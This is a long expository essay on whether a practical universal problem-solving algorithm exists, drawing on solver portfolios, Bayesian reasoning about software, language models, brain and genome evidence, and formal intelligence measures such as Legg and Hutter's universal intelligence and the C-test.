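| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Alternating between both | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,110 | 1,210 | 240 | 120 |

If the chooser needs one second per instance and always chooses correctly, the portfolio takes 123 seconds. If it picks the wrong solver for instance 3, the portfolio takes 223 seconds, which is slightly faster than alternating. With 20 solvers, alternating could take 20 times as long as the best one, so a good chooser matters more.

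Portfolios could not succeed if one solver were the fastest on every instance, so their success confirms part of the argument from absence. But a portfolio is also a single fixed procedure. It contains many specialised routines, as a database or a compiler does, so someone who looked inside might wrongly conclude that it was not general. Legg's theorem leads us to expect something similar, because a powerful predictor has to be long.

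A portfolio cannot solve an instance that none of its members can solve. Its chooser learns from earlier instances, so it may choose badly on a new kind of problem. To approach a universal algorithm, a portfolio would also need a way to produce new members.

### How much the absence should count

Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of a universal algorithm from software should change someone's mind. Suppose they start with a 20% probability that a practical universal algorithm exists. If it were cheap and easy to find, there might be only a 10% chance that programmers would not be using it by now. If none existed, software would look as it does with a probability of, say, 95%. The remaining 5% allows for some limited method that happened to serve almost everywhere. The new probability is then

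$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.78} \approx 3\%.$$

Now suppose that the algorithm would be expensive to run, hard to find, or dependent on vast amounts of training data. Its absence would then be likely even if it existed. With a chance of 90% instead of 10%, the result is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.90}{0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.18}{0.94} \approx 19\%.$$

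The same observation nearly rules out an algorithm that needs little compute, but it is almost no evidence against one that needs a lot. A careful judge would consider both possibilities. If the 20% consists of 5% for a low-compute algorithm and 15% for a high-compute one, the first falls to about 0.6% and the second stays at 15%, for a total of just under 16%.

There are good reasons to expect specialised routines even in a world with a fairly fast general algorithm. A company writes a routine once and may run it billions of times. Suppose a specialised routine costs \$100,000 to write and saves a hundredth of a cent per run compared with the general method. It pays for itself after a billion runs, which a popular service can reach in days. Some routines also have strict deadlines. A video player that shows 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each, so it can't use a codec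 that is ten times too slow. Where a routine runs rarely and has no deadline, people often use a spreadsheet or a general solver instead.

The lack of a general algorithm is therefore strongest as evidence where speed matters little and specialized algorithms take a lot of work to write. Until recently, most work with ordinary language met both conditions, and no general component existed for it.

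### Language models as a software component

Language models have filled that gap. A program can use the same model to summarise a complaint, find the date in a contract or translate a message. Each of these jobs used to need its own specialised program or a person. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cites a survey in which 71% of organisations used generative AI in at least one part of their business in 2024, up from 33% a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, 84% of respondents used AI tools for programming or planned to.

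Falling prices helped. According to the AI Index, the price of using a model that performs as well as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from \$20 per million tokens in November 2022 to \$0.07 in October 2024. Training is the expensive part. The same index estimates that the computing used to train GPT-4, from 2023, cost almost \$80 million.

Even at \$0.07 per million tokens, a language model is a very inefficient replacement for a good specialized program. To sort 1,000 short numbers, it has to read them and write them out again, which takes at least 2,000 tokens, or \$0.00014. A million such lists would cost \$140. If an ordinary processor core sorts a list in 50 microseconds and rents for five cents an hour, it sorts all million lists for less than a tenth of a cent. It makes more sense to have the model write a sorting program, which might take 100 tokens, and run that program on every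 list.

A general method can compress data better than specialized codecs, but it can also need much more memory and computation. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress data by predicting what came next. It reduced samples of speech to 16.4% of their original size, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. It reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. But Chinchilla has 70 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it does so much arithmetic for every token that it would be impractical for playing music on a phone.

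Language models have helped with scheduling by writing specialised code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, tests the results and keeps the best ones. It produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google reported that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. The scheduler assigns jobs by running this rule rather than a language model. Engineers can read the rule, and it takes almost no time to run.

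The same approach works for planning. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp reported in 2025 that language models often failed at writing whole plans. The researchers instead asked the models for short programs that estimate the distance to the goal in one type of puzzle, kept the program that did best on training problems, and used it in an ordinary search. This search solved more new problems than searches using the best general-purpose estimates, and every plan it found was correct because it followed the rules of the puzzle.

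These cases weaken the argument from absence in two ways. First, in 2015 nobody had a general component for language, and someone who used the 10% figure for an algorithm that needs little computing power would have put the chance of one at about 3%. But gradient descent was already decades old. Programmers still needed a suitable network design and much more computing power and text, so the 90% figure would have been closer to the truth.

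A general solver's most efficient way to handle a repeated task may be to write a specialised algorithm for it, as with the AI-generated algorithms for spanning trees. If so, software will be full of specialised routines whether or not a general solver exists. The chance of seeing those routines is about 95% in either case, so seeing them leaves the probability that a general solver exists at 20%.

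Language models are still not a universal algorithm as the practical claim defines it, because they come with no bound on the slowdown factor and their success on a new problem depends on what they have learned. If a component this general is twice as likely to appear in a world where a compute-intensive universal algorithm is possible as in one where it is not, the arrival of language models raises the 19% estimate from the earlier calculation to about 32%. Someone who thinks that the variety of the training text fully explains what the models can do would leave the estimate at 19%.

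## Evidence from people and brains

People are the obvious example of a general problem solver. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) lists some of the jobs that one colleague did over a couple of years, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The colleague did most of them only once. If one method handles all these jobs, the practical claim looks much more plausible. But the brain could instead hold a large collection of specialised methods, like a portfolio of solvers.

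Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a conglomerate of special cases. The AI pioneer John McCarthy leaned towards simple principles. He thought human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project part coming after the ideas. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of specialized tools.

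### Brain size and separate origins

If intelligence comes mostly from one method, evolution could raise it by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding circuits. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, extra brain tissue should help little. Salamon and colleagues compare such a collection to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second. They cite studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence among people, among rats and across species.

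Among people, brain size correlates only weakly with intelligence test scores. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put the correlation at 0.24 in 2015, so brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. Comparisons between species are more informative. Suzana Herculano-Houzel found in 2009 that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. But a bigger brain also has room for more specialised parts, so size alone can't show whether a universal problem-solving algorithm exists.

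Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems fairly easy to evolve from an animal like that. Nervous systems themselves may have been a rare accident, and we can't tell how rare from our own existence, because only planets where they evolved have anyone to ask the question. The separate origins also don't show that all these animals learn by the same method. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals.

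People's weaknesses are evidence against a universal algorithm. People see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which their ancestors never needed. Salamon and colleagues suggest that people handle new kinds of problem by reusing old abilities, for example by picturing an abstract idea. They conclude that the evidence "weakly" favours simple principles, but the biological part of it seems to offer even less support.

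### How much the genes can specify

A brain's genetic instructions limit how complicated its built-in methods can be. In "Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?", an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen estimates the length of these instructions from the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. The genomes differ at about 125 million of 3 billion positions. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to record, so the differences amount to 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English.

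He compares this with a full description of an adult brain's wiring. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, and describing each with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits in total. The table also includes the figure for the whole human genome.

| Description | Bits | How many times longer the wiring description is |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-related difference from chimpanzees | $1.25 \times 10^{8}$ | 560 million |
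| Whole difference from chimpanzees | $2.5 \times 10^{8}$ | 280 million |
| Whole human genome | $6 \times 10^{9}$ | 12 million |
| Full wiring | $7 \times 10^{16}$ | 1 |

The genes therefore have to specify rules by which a brain grows and learns, rather than each connection, while experience and chance supply the rest. This holds even if Nielsen's guesses are wrong, because the whole genome is 12 million times too short to specify every connection.

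The figure of 125 million bits is much less reliable. Nielsen chose the share of one half "for the sake of argument". He counts the letters that differ but not the information needed to locate them, which makes the estimate too low. He also counts differences that have no effect, probably the great majority, which makes it too high. His most important assumption, which he admits is a guess, is that the interesting principles lie in what separates people from chimpanzees. If a chimpanzee's brain already contains most of what matters, the relevant number could be closer to the figure for the whole genome.

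A limit of 125 million bits leaves room for a thousand specialised mechanisms of 125,000 bits each, so it doesn't imply a single method either. Nielsen likes the idea of a simple algorithm because it encourages research, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one that fits into a thousand lines of code. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, that would be 320,000 bits, roughly a four-hundredth of his estimate.

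The estimate fits Legg's theorem, which allows a short program to become powerful by absorbing data. It also shows why blind search could not find such a program: the slowdown factor would be $2^{125{,}000{,}000}$. Evolution worked through a long series of small changes, each useful or at least harmless, so it resembles Solomonoff's training sequences more than universal search.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

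If the brain has a common learning method, a region that normally handles one sense should be able to learn to handle another. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). In newborn animals, they cut the usual inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as it developed.

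In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular tilt, and neighbouring cells mostly respond best to similar tilts, forming an orderly map. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones and recorded the activity of the cortex. The rewired auditory cortex had developed a similar map. Its cells were as selective for tilt as those in a normal visual cortex, but the map was less regular. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres (points around which the preferred tilts are arranged like the blades of a pinwheel) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the normal visual cortex. The pattern of long-range connections within the rewired cortex was about halfway between the normal auditory and visual patterns.

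*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up experiment that tested whether the ferrets could see with the rewired auditory cortex. Researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to light and sound. The ferrets still recognised light as light after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side, but mostly failed once the researchers had also destroyed the rewired cortex. Using the rewired cortex, the ferrets could tell wider stripes from narrower ones, but they saw less detail than through the normal pathway, and the tests did not cover anything as demanding as recognising an object. Later experiments showed that the rewired cortex also became less precise in its responses to sound.

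Makin and Krakauer accept these results but reject the popular conclusion that any part of the cortex can take on any job. The auditory and visual areas already have similar circuits, so the rewired area could apply its usual operation to a new input. It is not known whether the same would happen in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and has a different structure. Injuries also suggest strict limits, since most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. Some children keep normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which also take part in language in healthy people.

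Makin and Krakauer's explanation still partly supports the idea of a common method, because it implies that at least two senses share one. But seeing and hearing are similar problems, so a method that works for both may not work for a very different problem, such as finding housing for 13 people.

### The case for many specialised parts

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, expected no common method. In *The Society of Mind*, he wrote of intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick," and described the mind as a large society of simple processes that differ greatly. He later pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which demonstrably do different jobs.

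Nielsen replies that different brain regions may still arise from common principles, just as gravity explains the different motions of planets and comets. Even if they do, a common origin would not make them one algorithm, since the same compiler can produce a chess program and a payroll program.

Cosmides and Tooby hold that evolution equipped people with separate tools for the problems their ancestors faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. Each of four cards has a drink on one side and the drinker's age on the other, and the visible sides show beer, cola, 22 and 16. To check that everyone who drinks beer is over 19, someone must turn over the beer and 16 cards. Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that nearly three quarters of students solved this version, while none solved a version with letters and numbers that has the same logical form. In 1989 Cosmides attributed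 such results to a specialised ability to detect cheats.

Dan Sperber and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 1995, showing that careful wording also makes versions without any cheating much easier. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with people using a general method that works on the logical form of a problem, because both versions would be equally easy for such a method, as they would be for a SAT solver.

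### Whether the cortex has one learning rule

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, runs a single general-purpose algorithm throughout. *How uniform is the neocortex?* contrasts this with the view that different regions of the neocortex do fundamentally different things.

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) defends a modern version of Mountcastle's idea. According to this theory, the cortex predicts what will happen next, and the actual outcome arrives about a tenth of a second later. The connection between two cells gets stronger if their activity rises from prediction to outcome, and weaker if it falls. Across many layers of cells, this approximates the gradient descent that trains artificial neural networks.

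The theory has some direct support. In 2026 Jang and colleagues stimulated pairs of connected cells outside the living brain for two consecutive tenths of a second, either changing the rate between them or keeping it constant. Going from 25 to 50 pulses a second strengthened the connection, and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. Constant stimulation at either rate left it unchanged. An older theory, in which cells that are active together strengthen their connection, would predict the largest gain from a constant 50. O'Reilly's claim to have the only sufficient account of cortical learning goes well beyond this evidence, which covers only individual connections under artificial stimulation. O'Reilly also allows for a separate, faster learning rule in the neurons that carry the cortex's output.

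Observations in living animals make a single learning rule look unlikely. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual connections in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Connections on branches near the base of a cell grew stronger if they were active when the cell fired, while those on branches near the top grew stronger if neighbouring connections were active at the same time. When the researchers blocked the cell's firing, learning declined at the base but continued at the top.

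So the same cell uses at least two rules. This doesn't refute Mountcastle, since one algorithm can contain several kinds of instruction, and every region might use the same combination. But it rules out the simplest form of his idea. The neocortex is also only part of the brain. About four fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, which has quite different circuits.

### Planning with simplified problems

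People might share a general method at the level of thinking even if their cells follow many rules. Wentworth argues that they use general-purpose search, a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. He thinks that people mostly do this by ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution to guide the search for a full plan. Producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is how many people imagine search, would be far too slow.

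His example is a grocery trip. With 12 shops and 100 half-hour slots in the week, there are 1,200 possible combinations.

1. Ignore everything except time. A look through the 100 slots shows that only three are free.
2. Bring back the constraint that frozen food must not melt. Only one of the three slots comes just before going home.
3. Choose a shop. Of the 12, take the one nearest to the previous appointment.

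This takes 100 + 3 + 12 = 115 checks. Adding a choice with ten options would raise the number of combinations to 12,000 but add only ten checks. The saving depends on the choices being nearly independent. If every nearby shop is closed in the chosen slot, the planner has to go back a step.

Ignoring constraints works for many kinds of problem, including the puzzles that planning software solves. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide. Wentworth adds that such guides often depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar can start from the calendar whether planning a meeting, a holiday or a cinema trip.

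In the comments, Leon Lang objects that solving the simplified problem still takes trial and error, as when someone goes through a list of shops to see which are open. Wentworth answers that trial and error takes little effort once the problem is small. More seriously, Lang doubts that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because the planner must already understand the problem well enough to see which constraints to drop. Starting with the calendar helps only someone who knows that time is scarce, and the General Problem Solver similarly needed a person to rank the differences for it. Oliver Sourbut objects that the definition is too broad, since it could include a fixed formula for fitting a line to data. Ivan Vendrov finds the argument about simplified problems convincing, but disputes Wentworth's further claim that training neural networks favours compact, general methods. If it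 did, Vendrov says, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they manage a factor of about two.

Wentworth claims that this search solves a broad range of problems in a realistic environment. He doesn't claim that it solves every problem with a short description, which he notes would be NP-hard.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* proposes that other animals lack this ability, and gives the example of a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think. Without playing a game, this person can work out that the centre is a good square because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge square on two. The post attributes this to a planning algorithm that can use any new concept at once, without practice. A commenter replies that other animals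 also plan and form abstractions, and that people pulled ahead because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge. If the commenter is right, people's advantage comes largely from their training data. The example fits this view, since the player needs language to learn the rules.

### Whether people are general at all

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people only seem general to themselves. In chess, for example, he said they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that an architecture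 like the brain's can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors then set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, it has limited time, memory and attention, so it can deal with only a tiny part of all possible problems.

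The two sides are mostly talking about different claims, as are the other writers on human intelligence.

| Who | Version of the claim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Eventual | Brains can learn anything computable, given unlimited resources |
| LeCun; Goldfeder and colleagues | Practical, for all tasks | False of people, whose resources are limited |
| Wentworth | Practical, for a broad range of realistic tasks | True of people's planning |
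| Minsky; Cosmides and Tooby | Practical, with a single simple method | False of people, who use many methods |

Hassabis's statement is too strong if taken literally, because by Putnam's argument every computable learner fails on some computable sequence, however much time and data it has. The statement is true if the data may include instructions. A person with enough pencils and paper can follow any program, and at one step a second would be a billion times slower than a computer that takes a billion steps a second. This satisfies the constant-factor claim, with a factor of $10^9$, provided that somebody supplies the right program. But any programmable computer can do the same, so this kind of generality isn't unique to brains.

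Goldfeder and colleagues' point about the vast number of possible problems is weak too. A typical yes-or-no function of 60 yes-or-no inputs has no description much shorter than its full table of $2^{60}$ bits, which is about 16 times as long as Nielsen's description of a brain's wiring. Nobody could learn such a function, and a specialist couldn't fit it into a brain-sized memory either. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) makes the same reply to the complaint that people can't predict what a random program will do, saying that nothing with limited computing power can. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no free lunch theorem, but that argument has the same weakness.

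Chess is much better evidence, because a specialist exists and wins easily. The gap is even larger in arithmetic. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by hand takes perhaps five minutes, while a processor needs about a nanosecond, so the slowdown factor is around $3 \times 10^{11}$. By this measure, an unaided person is far from being a universal algorithm in the sense of the practical claim.

But people don't have to work unaided. The same person can spend the five minutes writing a multiplication program and then multiply at the processor's speed. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, although that took about half a century.

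The 2014 post suggests why building specialists might nevertheless be a better use of effort. It scores minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get a mind's power. If minds with abilities of (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take the same effort to build, the generalist has a power of 1,000 and the specialist 2,500. The numbers are invented, and a commenter asks how this view fits with history. People became chemical engineers, programmers and thousands of other kinds of expert before evolution produced any animal specialised for those jobs. The author replies that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, which concedes that a fairly weak general ability was enough for people to enter all those fields.

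Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge the system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They refuse to call it general, but it would still be a general problem solver for useful tasks, as would Drexler's service for developing other services.

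## Choosing test problems from the space of all problems

Goldfeder and colleagues would judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new skills, but a tester first has to choose which skills to test. No finite test covers every problem, and a uniform sample of all possible problems would contain almost none with a pattern. The tester therefore has to give some problems more weight than others.

### The universal intelligence measure

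The most general proposal is in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that measures success, and the agent then chooses an action.

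In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If a correct guess in round $k$ earns a reward of $2^{-k}$, the total reward never exceeds 1. Always guessing one head earns an expected total of 1/2, and always guessing two heads earns 1/4.

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

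$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.

The weights follow Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses, so the measure favours agents that look for simple explanations first. If the coin game took 12 bits to describe, the first player's lead of 1/4 would add $\frac{1}{4} \times 2^{-12}$, or 1/16,384, to that player's score.

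AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and chooses the action with the largest expected reward over the whole future. No algorithm computes $K$, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. The sum that defines $\Upsilon$ also has infinitely many terms.

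Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing time out of their definition. An agent that thinks for a billion years between moves scores as well as one that makes the same moves immediately. A high score would therefore support the claim that an agent can solve problems eventually, but not the claim that it can solve them in a practical amount of time.

### How much the simple environments count

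A 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 20-bit environment 1/1,048,576, so the 5-bit environment counts 32,768 times as much. An agent that earns full reward in one 5-bit environment and nothing in a thousand 20-bit ones scores about 33 times as high as an agent that does the opposite. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds about $10^{-301}$ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. By their measure, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a program that just records which action has paid best after each observation.

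Complex environments are more numerous, which partly makes up for their low individual weights. But the weights of all environments can't add up to more than 1, so beyond some length, all longer environments together count for almost nothing. In an extreme case with one environment of each length, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent with full marks up to 20 bits and none beyond then scores 0.999999, while an agent that earns 90% everywhere scores 0.9. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, doubt that the first kind of agent is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

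### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the reference machine, which is the language the tester uses to write the environments. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect if the languages were simple and the agents capable. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that changing the language can reverse the ranking.

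Their proof uses an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. A tester can construct a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the other 0.1% among all environments in the same proportions as the original machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program, but an agent's first action now determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The tester can therefore give AIXI a score below 0.001 by making hell follow whichever action AIXI takes first on the original machine. A related construction can give any chosen computable agent, even one that does nothing, almost the highest possible score.

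Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language than choosing actions is. A predictor with a badly chosen language makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because new data arrive whatever it predicts. An agent, however, sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior makes it nearly certain that any change of routine leads to hell, it never tries one and never finds out that the prior was wrong.

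A tester can't solve this problem by requiring a natural reference machine, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but found that his equations have no solution. A tester could instead require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard one, but Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the standard. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the heaven-and-hell machine, which has a short description and needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary program, since $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$.

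Without weighting the environments, a tester could call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent, however bad, meets this definition, because for any rival, some environment rewards the agent and punishes the rival from the first moment their actions differ.

Letting the agent practice before the test is a more promising reply. In the heaven-and-hell case, an agent that can start again needs only a couple of attempts to find the right first action. But during practice the agent learns about the tester's mixture of environments, so its score still depends on that mixture. A careful tester would publish the language and repeat the test in several quite different languages.

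### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run. They wrote environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, to which they added a command for random numbers. They drew each program at random, symbol by symbol. Short programs come up more often this way, so a plain average over $N$ programs replaces the weighted sum:

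$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. Rewards ran from −100 to 100, and each program ran twice, the second time with the signs reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 work on the theory of such agents, puts the random agent at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

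Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, and an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action scored second lowest. Three versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did worse relative to the other agents in shorter runs, because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

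The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order of the signals. This is modest evidence that a simple language avoids the worst of Leike and Hutter's problem. But the variants were all similar, and Legg and Veness tried only one language, BF.

Nearly 40% of the programs that met Legg and Veness's conditions had ten symbols or fewer. To get more precise scores from the same effort, they sampled more often where results varied most and corrected the average for this. This reduced the share of such short programs to 20%. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, while many with 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them.

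### Letter series with a known complexity

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, avoids Kolmogorov complexity by using a computable relative that Levin had defined:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p)\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p)$ the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps gives a value of about 30. Raising 2 to that power gives $2^{\ell} \cdot t$, which is Levin's bound for universal search without its small constant factor. So $Kt$ is roughly the logarithm of the time that universal search would need to find the object.

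Each question is a series of letters to continue or complete. Legg and Hutter reproduce several, including these:

| Complexity | Series | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | Three letters forward each time | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | Two series take turns, one going back by one letter and the other forward by two | g |
| 13 | a, y, w, ?, w, u, w, u, s | Groups of three that go back by two letters, each group starting two letters earlier | y |

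The test includes a series only if its simplest explanation is much simpler than any alternative. This gives every question one clear answer and makes the choice of language matter less. Preparing hard questions takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) report in *Measuring universal intelligence* that people's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The researchers had planned to test machines next. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small Perl program that did fairly well on many IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) treat the program's success as the main argument against giving such tests to machines in *On the universality of cognitive tests*. A person who continues letter series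 well is usually good at other things too, but a program that does so may be able to do nothing else.

### The anytime test and a trial with people

The C-test also leaves out exploration, because nothing the solver does affects what it sees next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore designed an interactive test for people, animals and machines. The tester can stop this "anytime" test at any moment, and more time gives a more accurate score. The environments become more complex and faster as the subject succeeds, and the score reflects how far the subject gets. Every environment must let the subject's actions affect its rewards, and a subject that acts at random must get an average reward of zero. These conditions remove many environments that count toward the Legg–Hutter measure but don't distinguish between subjects, such as one that always gives the same reward.

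Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe a prototype test called Λone. The subject moves between cells joined by arrows. Two other figures, Good and Evil, follow fixed patterns of movement. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell and Evil leaves a negative reward, and the subject collects whatever is in the cell it enters. The test has seven environments with three to nine cells each. It allows 20 to 80 moves per environment and 350 moves in total. At four seconds a move, a person needs about 23 minutes. People saw abstract symbols on a screen, because a picture such as a skull would have revealed which figure was Evil.

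Before the trial, Insa Cabrera (2011) set out two checks in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*: Q-learning's scores should make sense for the environments' complexity, and the gap between people and Q-learning should match the real difference in intelligence. The test passed the first check, since Q-learning's rewards varied with theoretical difficulty as expected and differed reasonably from those of simpler methods such as random moves. It failed the second because people did not do better than Q-learning.

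The researchers blame the test because its environments were simple and free of noise, Good and Evil didn't react to the subject, and nothing learned in one environment helped in the next. The small number of possible arrangements supports this explanation. With three cells, the subject, Good and Evil can be arranged in only $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ ways, because Good and Evil never share a cell. With nine cells there are 648. A program can store a table of that size without understanding anything, while a person has to remember it all. Legg and Veness similarly suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

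Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype works as a test for all kinds of subject but doesn't measure intelligence properly. They may be right, but the second check assumed the answer. If testers reject every test on which people fail to beat Q-learning, the remaining tests can't provide independent evidence that people are more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

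### Questions with quickly checkable answers

Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, chooses problems by how easily a tester can score them. In each test, a problem generator uses random bits to produce a problem and some secret data, and a checker scores the answer in polynomial time. For factoring, the secret data would be the primes that the generator multiplied. The solver may submit any number of trial answers before requesting the next problem. The solver's result is its total score as a function of time, so speed affects the result.

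Smith restricts the tests to problems whose answers can be checked quickly, mainly because a tester otherwise can't justify the scores to a sceptic and may not even be able to calculate them. He also argues that little is lost by this restriction. A solver that can never learn to find a factor of 9,797 is clearly not intelligent, and one that did as well as possible on all checkable questions would surpass every human mathematician, because a proof of at most 200 pages is a checkable answer. Smith requires only the checking to be fast, so Legg and Hutter are wrong to object that he allows only problems in P. They are right that the problems involve no interaction with an environment and that Smith leaves it to other researchers to think up the tests.

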